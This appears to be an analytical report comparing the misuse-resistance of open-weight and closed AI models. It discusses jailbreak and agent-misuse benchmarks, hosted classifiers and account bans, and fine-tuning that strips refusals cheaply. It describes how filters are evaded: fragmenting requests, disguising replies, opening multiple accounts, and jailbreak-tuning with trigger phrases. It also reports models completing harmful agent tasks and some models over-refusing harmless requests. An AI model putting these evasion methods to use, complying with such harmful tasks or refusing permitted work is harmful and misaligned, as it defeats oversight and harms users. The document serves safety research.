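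CAISI designed the test to compare countries, and the US Commerce Secretary introduced it as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". But nine months later, GLM-5.2, which is also Chinese and open-weight, refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI chose the best of 30 jailbreaks. The two evaluations may not have used the same requests, so the exact gap between their scores is unreliable, but two open-weight models from the same country scored near opposite ends of the scale.

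### Harmful tasks for agents

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models acting as agents would carry out harmful actions, rather than write harmful answers. The tests ran in simulated copies of email accounts, payment services, customer databases and other workplace software, grouped into 14 domains. In 1,878 of the tasks, the attacker is the user, who tells the agent to do something harmful. A program then checks whether the harm took place in the simulated environment, for example whether a forbidden payment went through. An attack therefore succeeds only if the model both agrees to the task and manages to finish it.

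Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b completed 70.0% of the direct malicious tasks in file management when an automated attacker had rewritten the requests to look legitimate, often by claiming some kind of authority. When they gave the agents the plain malicious instructions in this domain, no model they tried, including gpt-oss-120b, completed any of the tasks. They cite the 70.0% figure as a sign that open-weight models lag well behind closed ones in safety, but it can easily mislead readers who don't know that it applies to the rewritten requests.

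On the rewritten requests, several closed models completed more of the harmful file-management tasks than gpt-oss-120b, which completed 70.0%. GPT-5.4 completed 84.0%, GPT-5.2 83.6% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 73.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 26.2% and 22.6%. The gpt-oss-120b result therefore falls in the middle of a wide range of results for closed models, which contradicts the conclusion that Chen and colleagues draw from it.

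The averages across all 14 domains are more useful. They also show how much the results depend on the agent framework, the software that gives a model its tools and standing instructions.

| Framework | Model | Weights | Harmful tasks completed | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | Closed | 58.8% | 80.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | Closed | 51.0% | 85.3% |
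| OpenAI Agents SDK | gpt-oss-120b | Open | 46.5% | 36.2% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open | 59.6% | 83.3% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | Closed | 38.6% | 78.5% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | Closed | 28.9% | 86.3% |
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 47.9% | 87.0% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 26.9% | 80.8% |

The three OpenClaw rows give the best support for the view that open-weight models are easier to misuse. All three models were good at harmless tasks, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed far more of the harmful ones than the two closed models did. But GPT-5.2's score changed by 20.2 points between OpenClaw and OpenAI's framework, almost as much as the 21-point difference between GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro within OpenClaw. DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenClaw therefore scored almost the same as GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's framework.

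Among the OpenAI models, the open-weight one has the lowest score, but this may be due more to limited ability than to caution. It finished only 36.2% of harmless tasks, and Chen and colleagues report that it agreed to most attacks but then often failed to carry them out.

How the attacks were built also affects the ranking. An automated attacker had up to ten rounds to refine each attack against a stand-in agent, such as GPT-5.1 running in OpenAI's framework, and the benchmark kept attacks that worked. These attacks probably transfer best to similar agents, so GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in the same framework may look weaker, compared with the Claude and DeepSeek models, than they would against attacks tuned on a different agent.

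### Plain instructions to a hospital robot

The largest comparison by number of models used no jailbreaks. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 72 language models control of a simulated robot in a patient's room. They used OpenAI models to help write 270 harmful instructions in nine categories, such as ignoring an emergency alarm, exposing a patient's records and stealing medical supplies. Each model could refuse or reply with a plan built from the robot's 11 skills. GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply breached any of the American Medical Association's principles of ethics. A model's violation rate was the share of its replies judged to be breaches.

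The median violation rate was 72.8% for the 46 open-weight models and 23.7% for the 26 closed ones. Nakao and Takemoto also rewrote each instruction into a harmless counterpart. Across the 72 models, they found no significant relationship between violating the ethical principles and refusing the harmless instructions, so the closed models' low rates did not come from refusing everything. Some of the safer models did refuse too much, including Claude Opus 4.6, which refused 33.5% of the harmless instructions.

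A January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, had a violation rate of 93.3%, as high as the least safe open-weight models. It predates recent advances in safety training. Across all 72 models, newer ones tended to have lower rates (a rank correlation of −0.61, where −1 would mean that every newer model had a lower rate than every older one). The open-weight models ranged from 0.6 billion to 685 billion parameters, and developers had fine-tuned 14 of the 46 for medicine. Few people choosing between a leading open model and a leading closed one would consider most of these open-weight models.

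To separate age from size, Nakao and Takemoto fitted a statistical model to 45 of the open-weight models. In round terms it predicts

violation rate = 69.2% − 10.5 × size − 13.0 × release date

Size (on a logarithmic scale) and release date are measured in standard deviations above the average for these models, and the coefficients are in percentage points. An open-weight model one standard deviation above average on both measures has a predicted rate of 45.7%. At two standard deviations on both, the prediction falls to 22.2%, slightly below the median for closed models. The second prediction is only a rough guide because it extrapolates towards the edge of the data, but it shows that differences in age and size could produce most of the gap.

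Other parts of the data suggest that age alone does not explain the difference between open and closed models. When Nakao and Takemoto plotted violation rates against release date, the trend lines for the two groups were roughly parallel, with the closed models lower throughout. Model size might explain the remaining difference, but outsiders cannot check because developers do not publish the sizes of their closed models. Better safety training might also explain it, as might filters on the hosted services through which the researchers reached the closed models.

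The task also differs from the misuse that most worries governments. An instruction to change the settings on a life-support machine can be harmful or routine depending on the circumstances, so a model that would refuse an obvious attack can still comply because it misjudges the situation. More models complied with instructions to manipulate devices or delay an emergency response than with instructions to destroy or steal things. A small model may not recognise the danger, so the benchmark measures understanding as well as refusal.

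### What these comparisons cannot separate

A model run with the same settings and instructions gives the same distribution of replies to a prompt whether or not its weights are public. If an open-weight model complies more often than a closed one with identical prompts, the cause must be something that tends to accompany openness. Possible causes include missing filters, less safety training, and differences in age, size or ability.

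Filters are the hardest of these to separate from openness in CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment, where every closed model had its developer's filters and no open-weight model had any. Suppose that the compliance rate *y* depends on openness and filters like this:

*y* = *a* + *b* × open + *c* × filtered

Each of the two labels is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and *b* stands for whatever goes along with openness apart from filters. In this test "filtered" is always 1 − open, so the equation becomes

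*y* = (*a* + *c*) + (*b* − *c*) × open

The test can measure only *b* − *c*. A gap of 30 percentage points could mean that *b* is 30 and filters do nothing, or that *b* is zero and filters cut compliance by 30 points. Sending more requests would make the estimate of the gap more precise but would not show how much of it comes from filters. To find that out, researchers need an open-weight model with filters or a closed one without them. CAISI had access to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with the filters off, but it used those versions to measure ability and turned the filters back on for the safeguard tests.

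Developers' effort may also differ between the open and closed models. All the open-weight models in CAISI's GLM-5.2 comparison came from Chinese companies and all the closed ones from American companies, so the developers' nationality, resources and priorities changed along with access to the weights. A company might spend less on refusal training because it knows users can remove it. In that case openness would affect safety indirectly, through the developer's decisions before release. None of these tests measured each company's effort.

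A business choosing a model may only need to know the combined gap, because it will get the model, the training and the filters as a package. The cause of the gap matters more to a government or developer deciding what to change. Better refusal training could close a gap caused by neglected training, but it would not fix the lack of filters when someone runs the model on their own computer.

### The spread within each group

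Open-weight models differ substantially in how well they resist jailbreaks, and they are not consistently worse than closed ones, so openness does not appear to bring a fixed disadvantage. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) compared eight open-weight models using 264 prompts across 11 kinds of harm. On average, jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe replies from 11.08% to 18.65%. The average increase was about 21 percentage points for the three models with no more than 31 billion parameters. Of the five larger models, three gave fewer unsafe replies when attacked, and a fourth gave only slightly more.

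Maple and colleagues are cautious about the improvements under attack. A model may fail to understand a disguised request, or it may refuse because the prompt is styled like a jailbreak, regardless of what the request is about. Errors by the automated graders could also contribute. The link with size is based on only eight models.

An average across attacks can also hide a serious weakness. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every plain harmful request they sent through DeepSeek's official service. But three attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. One was a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged. If one attack out of 11 always works and the others never do, the average success rate is only 9%, even though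 an attacker who uses the working one will succeed every time.

Scores from different studies should not be compared directly, because the studies used jailbreaks differently. CAISI reported the best of 30 jailbreaks for each model, Maple and colleagues averaged over 11, and Nakao and Takemoto used no jailbreaks. Nguyen and colleagues found that changing only the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks on the same models. The spread of scores within one study is therefore better evidence than a difference in scores between studies.

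Closed models vary as much as open ones. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them in July 2026 on requests about weapons and cyberattacks. It tried 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 chosen by experts, and called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area. The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an estimated $58 and $278 per jailbreak. Of the expert combinations, 385 were universal for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither method found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

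All four companies keep their weights private and could have put filters around their models, so closed access evidently does not guarantee strong protection. The failure to find a universal jailbreak for two of the models does not prove that none exists. Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks, which adjust to a model's replies and can be more powerful.

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) directly compares open and closed models using one stylistic jailbreak and finds no consistent advantage for closed models. Among closed models, success rates ranged from 10% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The jailbreak succeeded 85% of the time on one open-weight model from the French company Mistral and 50% of the time on a more resistant open model. Success rates differed much more between developers than between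 open and closed models. These results may not hold for other types of attack, but they agree with the wide spread that Timm and colleagues found.

Chen and colleagues made the closest comparison to a matched pair, running the open-weight gpt-oss-120b and the closed GPT-5.2 on coding tasks in the same framework. OpenAI made both models, so the comparison avoids differences between companies, though the models' training may still differ. Each model completed 27.5% of the tasks when given plain malicious instructions. With rewritten instructions, gpt-oss-120b completed 60.0% and GPT-5.2 completed 62.5%.

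However, GPT-5.2 succeeded 93.6% of the time on harmless coding tasks, and gpt-oss-120b only 49.5%. Despite this gap, gpt-oss-120b did about as much harm, so it may have agreed to harmful requests more often and failed at more of them. Testing a single model with and without filters avoids this problem because its training, age, size and ability stay the same.

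## Tests with and without filters: what a hosted service adds

Tests that run a single model with and without filters can isolate the filters' effect. AI companies have run most of these tests on their own closed models, where they control the filters. CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with hosted models could not isolate this effect because it left the closed models' safeguards in place.

### How a host's protections work together

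A hosted service can check a conversation at several points. An input classifier, usually a smaller AI model trained to recognise harmful requests, examines the prompt before the main model replies. An output classifier examines the reply as it appears and can cut it off partway. The provider can also look for patterns across an account's conversations, such as repeated attempts at the same forbidden task, and restrict or ban the account. If a jailbreak gets past all of these checks, the provider can retrain the classifiers to block it, and the change takes effect for every user at once.

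OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes the filters used in a hosted service. A fast classifier picks out messages about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and sends them to a slower reasoning model, which blocks high-risk replies. For riskier uses, another classifier monitors the main model's internal activity and pauses the reply if harmful content seems likely to follow, so the host can intervene even when the model does not stop itself. On deliberately difficult test cases, the topic classifier and the reasoning model together caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. OpenAI may review, restrict or ban an account that repeatedly triggers the system.

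An attack has to get past every layer, so several imperfect layers can protect better than one good one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) call this defence in depth in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*. If a jailbreak beat a model's refusals 20% of the time, a filter missed 5% of the resulting replies, and the two failures were unrelated, the attack would work 1% of the time. Real failures are partly related, because a prompt that disguises its purpose well can get past both layers. OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make their failures less alike, according to the model's system card (2026).

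Most of these layers depend on someone other than the user running the model:

| Protection | Closed model, hosted by its developer | Open model, hosted by a company | Open model, self-hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned refusal | Yes | Yes | Until the user removes it |
| Input and output classifiers | Yes, on chosen subjects | If the company adds them | Only if the user wants them |
| Account monitoring and bans | Yes | If the company adds them | No |
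| Patches for new jailbreaks | Developer applies them to everyone | Company applies them to its own service | User can ignore them |
| Withdrawal of the model | Developer can end all access | Company can end its own service | Existing copies keep working |

The middle column shows that an open-weight model can be run with strong filters. OpenAI describes its reasoning monitor as similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model it publishes for such filtering, so a company hosting an open model can build something comparable. The company can also check its customers' identities, which *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as a measure that needs a central host. But these protections apply only to the company's own customers, since anyone else can run the same weights without them.

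### Anthropic's first classifier experiments

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested filters that Anthropic built against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what content to allow and block. For chemical weapons, the list allowed explanations of school chemistry but barred help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then wrote example requests and replies for each category. The researchers expanded this set by translating the examples, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. They then trained an input classifier and an output classifier on the results.

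After each token of a reply, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. Even if an attacker gets past the refusal training with a compliant opening, the system can still stop the reply 50 tokens later.

In the main automated test, the researchers ran thousands of jailbreak attempts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with and without classifiers. The attempts targeted ten questions about chemical weapons and used techniques that were not in the classifiers' training data. Without classifiers, 86% of the attempts succeeded, compared with fewer than 5% when classifiers were added. The researchers had first discarded prompts that failed even on a model with no refusal training, so learned refusal alone stopped only about one in seven of the attacks known to work on an unprotected model.

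A smaller test compared four levels of protection on a sample of prompts that human testers had written to attack an early version of the system.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No safety training, no classifiers | about 16% |
| Safety training only | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Safety training alone lowered the rate by 2 percentage points, and the two classifiers lowered it by another 13.5. The second row corresponds to a self-hosted model with its refusals intact, and the first row to one with its refusals removed. On these prompts, losing the filters mattered far more than also losing the refusals. That ranking may not hold for plain requests, which refusal training handles much better than it handles jailbreaks. The first row's figure is low because many testers had reworded the questions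 so heavily that even a fully compliant model no longer gave the forbidden information.

The human testers took part in a contest that offered up to $15,000 for a single technique that got the model to answer all ten weapons questions. Of the 405 people Anthropic invited, about 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. Nobody submitted a technique that answered all ten questions in even half the detail of an unprotected model. One report seemed to, but it had exploited a programming error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the reply. A filter can therefore fail because of an error in the software around it, even when it classifies the reply correctly.

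The contest focused on universal jailbreaks, techniques that work on most requests in a subject, because making a weapon involves many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the rate their most successful tester achieved. With ten independent steps, the attacker gets a detailed answer to every one only 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006). A universal jailbreak removes this obstacle, since a technique that works at one step will probably work at the next.

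The version that survived the contest was also unusable because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. The later version, which produced the drop from 86% to under 5%, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. It wrongly flagged chemistry questions noticeably more often than others, so people with a legitimate interest in chemistry were the most likely to be refused by mistake.

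### Cheaper filters, and attacks that got past them

Further testing showed that attackers could hide a request by scattering it in pieces through harmless text, or have the model disguise its reply to look harmless to a classifier that saw only the reply. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with an "exchange" classifier, which judges the reply together with the prompt. They also reduced the computation needed by using a simple detector, or probe, to screen conversations first. The probe reads the main model's internal activity, which takes almost no extra computation, and sends suspicious conversations to a full classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it sent about 5.5% of conversations.

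The paper compares four designs. It defines a high-risk flaw as an attack that produced answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | High-risk flaws found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
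| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The drop in cost is the best-supported result in the table. The final design costs less than a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier alone and refuses about one query in 2,000, so neither expense nor false alarms is now a good reason for a hosting company to go without filters.

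The evidence that the final design is also harder to break is weaker. At the first design's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The four designs also protected different Claude models, and the rewards and questions changed between rounds, so the filter was not the only difference.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design without finding a technique that got the model to answer all eight questions. Nobody found one in the contest for the previous design, which used two exchange classifiers, either. However, experts working outside that contest did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. A contest without a winner is therefore limited evidence about what a more determined attacker could do.

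Getting past the filter can also make the model less useful, a problem that self-hosting users avoid. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two of the earlier attacks affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other.

### One model under different safeguards

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 provide another comparison in which only the filters changed. The company used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak. Its success rate fell to 10.0% with the original safeguards on, and to zero after OpenAI added further protections.

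The drop from 83.0% to 10.0% is good evidence of what the filters contributed, because the model and the attack stayed the same. The 0% result is less informative, because OpenAI designed the extra protections after studying this attack. The 83.0% result is concerning for open-weight models because it shows that a jailbreak can leave a strong model's hacking ability almost intact when no filter stops it.

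Companies now also sell the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share one underlying model. Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. The underlying model is capable of dangerous work in both products, and Anthropic controls access to that capability through the service. A developer that published the weights could not limit the public to the Fable version.

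OpenAI has published figures for a similar arrangement. With its default safeguards, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that required a working demonstration of a software flaw. With the settings for vetted security professionals, it completed 92%. The gap may reflect changes in the model's own refusals as well as in the filters, but it shows that a hosted model's public behaviour reveals little about what its weights can do.

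Stricter safeguards can also block more legitimate requests. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, found that Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the main GPT-5.6 model. The share of harmless requests allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%.

### How long experts need to break a filtered model

An attack success rate depends on which attacks the researchers try. The UK AI Security Institute instead measures how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on biological misuse. The experts broke the earlier system in 10 minutes with a technique that was already public. The later one took them more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new technique. The institute attributes this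 kind of progress to extra layers of protection, including better safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks.

The comparison covers only two systems and one heavily defended subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute's team, calls time a "pretty rough metric". The time an attack takes depends on the attackers' skill and prior knowledge, and the institute expects a novice to take far longer. The team had broken every system it had tested by then, so the filters had made attacks harder but had not prevented them.

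Most of the extra protection applies only to subjects the developer has chosen. Davies reports that one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. The monitors OpenAI describes for GPT-5.6 and Astra cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so on other harmful subjects a user faces mainly the model's own refusals, and a hosted model offers much less added protection compared with a downloaded one.

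The time needed to break each developer's latest model also varied widely, from about 30 minutes to about five hours. The institute found that general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack; developers' effort appears to matter more.

Open-weight models broke faster than well-defended closed ones, but took about as long as closed models from less careful developers or in less protected subjects. The published summary of Davies's talk gives a ratio of 15 to 1 between closed and open systems. Such a ratio depends heavily on the closed model and subject compared, since closed models themselves differ by a factor of ten or more.

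Tests in 2026 show that strong filters can fail within a working day. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours, and that they appeared to preserve the model's hacking ability. The testers could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its rules. An ordinary attacker cannot, and would probably need more effort than these times suggest.

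GPT-6 Astra did better. Four private testing organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, although the company's own searches found some that produced help with building software attacks. Part of the improvement came from the model itself. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike a filter, this resistance would remain in a downloaded copy, at least until someone changed the weights.

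### Repeated attempts and account bans

Hosting also limits how many times an attacker can try. Suppose again that an attack works 1% of the time and that tries are independent. Someone who runs the model privately and tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). If a host bans the account after five tries, the same attack on the same model has about a 5% chance of succeeding (1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.05).

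How much the ban helps depends on how many tries the host notices. If monitoring flags only half of them and the ban comes at the fifth flag, the attacker gets about ten tries on average and a success rate of nearly 10%. An attacker who can open 20 accounts gets all 100 tries back. An attacker can also split a harmful project into steps that each look acceptable and spread them across sessions and accounts. OpenAI includes this danger in its planning for Astra.

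A limit on tries achieves less against a stronger attack. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers who use prompt injection (inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards) succeed about half the time within ten tries. If those tries were independent, each would work about 6.7% of the time, and an attacker limited to five tries would still succeed 29% of the time.

Real tries are rarely independent, and the errors run in both directions:

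- Some requests may be much harder than others. If an attack works 2% of the time on half of all requests and never on the rest, the average is still 1%, but 100 tries succeed on only 43% of requests.
- If the user turns off randomness in the model's replies, the same prompt gives essentially the same answer each time, so repeating it achieves almost nothing.
- Attackers learn from failure. Someone who rewrites the prompt after each refusal may do much better on the fiftieth try than on the first.
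- Hosts also respond. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts that it considers high-risk, which lowers the chance of success on later tries.

This calculation counts any harmful reply as a success, even if it isn't useful. A novice with 100 replies to a technical question may not be able to tell which is right. The 63% therefore overstates what an unskilled attacker gains from unlimited tries, although someone with enough expertise to check the answers could make full use of those tries.

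### Patching and recall

A jailbreak for a hosted model may stop working at any time, so an attacker may have to find new ones repeatedly. If a technique takes seven hours to find and the host blocks it a week later, the attacker can use it only for that week. If the attacker instead spends the seven hours finding a technique for a downloaded model, it will work on that copy for as long as anyone keeps it, and everyone else with a copy can use it too.

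A host can cut off all access to a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released the model on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then got past its safeguards and had it identify several software flaws, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw it had found. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

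The company then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The new classifier also raises more false alarms during routine programming. Anthropic had already set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. It argues that the Amazon technique unlocked only requests within this margin and exposed no ability unique to the model.

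With an open-weight model, neither the suspension nor the new classifier would have affected copies already downloaded. Anthropic also repeated the test on other models, and every one it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI's open-weight K2 series. If a hosted service blocks a request that an open-weight model can already fulfill, a determined user can switch to that model, so the host's control is most useful for abilities that no downloadable model yet has.

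## Experiments that change the weights

Since 2023, researchers have measured how much data and money it takes to remove a model's refusals by changing its weights, and how much of its ability the model keeps afterward. Most of their experiments used fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model gives a chosen set of answers. If θ stands for the released weights and Δθ for the change to them, training looks for the Δθ that minimises

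Σᵢ −log *P*(*a*ᵢ | *u*ᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where *u*ᵢ is a request in the training set and *a*ᵢ is the answer the trainer wants. A developer who wants refusals pairs harmful requests with refusals. Anyone else who can run the procedure can pair the same requests with compliant answers, and the mathematics works just as well.

### The first results and what they cost

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a closed model and an open one. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's paid service and Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model directly. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and counted the replies that GPT-4 gave the worst rating on a five-point scale.

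| Model | Training data | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Harmless instructions | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 10 harmful examples | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100 harmful examples | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | Harmless instructions | 0.3% | 16.1% |

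Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20. None of the training examples appeared in the test, so the models had generalised from a handful of cases to hundreds of new ones. Safety training had used thousands or millions of examples to teach the models to refuse. The wrapper account predicts this result, since it holds that the ability to answer was already there and ten examples were enough to expose it.

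In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) got similar results from eight open-weight models by five organisations, using 100 examples and an hour of computing on one GPU. They tested the models on three kinds of harm left out of the training data. The training examples were single questions in English, but the altered models also complied with harmful requests in other languages and in longer conversations. The models still handled ordinary requests. Yang and colleagues chose chat models over base models because chat models already follow instructions.

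Both experiments used fairly small open models, but Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, fine-tuned the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200, including producing the training data. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful questions (95%), and the fine-tuned version refused 5 (0.6%). Its score on a general knowledge test went from 62% to 63%. Later studies measured the quality of the harmful answers, which refusal counts do not show.

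On another set of harmful instructions, the original Llama 2 models still refused 35% to 55% of the time when given a simple jailbreak prompt. With the same prompt, the 7- and 70-billion-parameter models with altered weights never refused.

A single chip was enough because Lermen and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Where a layer of the network would compute *Wx* from an input *x*, the adapted layer computes

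*h* = *Wx* + *BAx*

and training changes only *A* and *B*. Suppose *W* is a grid of 8,000 by 8,000 numbers, or 64 million in all. If *B* is 8,000 by 10 and *A* is 10 by 8,000, they hold 160,000 numbers between them, a quarter of one per cent as many. The addition is also a small file that people can share separately from the model.

The chip time needed to remove a model's safety training fell from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024, according to *Badllama 3* (2024). The paper puts the price for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 at under $2.50, but this covers only computing, so it is not directly comparable with the $200 for Llama 2. Larger models cost more. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, a secondhand account of a 2026 evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, mentions a fine-tuning experiment that removed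 the model's protections for $500, which an individual could still afford.

### TamperBench: 21 models under one procedure

The early studies used different models, data and measures, so their results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering under a single procedure. Sixteen were ordinary releases, including base models, from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The other five were copies of the Llama 3 8B chat model that researchers had trained to resist attack.

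*Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, an announcement from the University of Waterloo, which led the work with the research group FAR.AI, describes the tested models as 21 of the most popular open-weight models. That is a slight overstatement, since the sample includes five experimental versions of one model and no model close in size to the strongest open releases.

Hossain and colleagues tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 models. For eight of the kinds, an automatic search ran 40 trials on each model, using earlier results to choose the next training settings, for a total of 6,720 trials (21 × 8 × 40). The ninth kind, which changes the model's internal activity, takes so much computation that they ran it with fixed settings. From each set of 40 trials, they discarded any altered model that had lost more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of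 knowledge and reasoning, and kept the remaining one with the highest StrongREJECT score. The results therefore describe what a persistent attacker could achieve, and a single careless attempt would often be less effective.

Every model reached a worst-case score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. The ratings behind these scores make them easier to interpret. Averaged over the malicious kinds of tampering, the Llama 3 8B chat model refused 10% of harmful requests, and its answers earned 4.82 out of 5 for being specific and 4.75 for being convincing. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, those ratings are about 0.96 and 0.94, which gives

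0.90 × (0.96 + 0.94) / 2 ≈ 0.85

and 0.85 is the average score that Hossain and colleagues report for the model. So it answered nine requests in ten, nearly always in a way the evaluator found detailed and believable. A second automatic evaluator gave the same model 0.76, and its scores showed much the same pattern across models. The exact level depends on the evaluator.

Six of the nine kinds of tampering trained the model on harmful material:

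| Kind of harmful training | Average StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning that sets helpfulness against safety | 0.84 |
| Plain harmful examples, changing all the weights | 0.82 |
| Plain harmful examples, low-rank adaptation | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with a trigger phrase | 0.79 |
| Harmful examples in another language | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with a harmless remark about style | 0.76 |

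*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a kind of fine-tuning in which the training examples add a jailbreak or some other fixed addition to the request. The model learns to comply when it sees that addition, and the attacker includes it in later requests. The version at the top of the table was the most harmful kind of tampering for 14 of the 21 models. But it leads ordinary harmful fine-tuning by only 0.02 or 0.03 points, so an attacker would lose little by using the ordinary method. The change to internal activity had a comparatively mild effect on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models.

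Larger models were no safer. In shorter searches of 30 trials, harmful low-rank adaptation brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86, against 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 0.93, against 0.83 for the 8-billion version. With the most effective form of jailbreak-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 and Qwen3-8B 0.89. The large models were trained on different data from that used in the main experiment, so the small gaps mean little, but the results show that the weakness extends to models with 70 billion parameters.

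### Why the test limits lost ability

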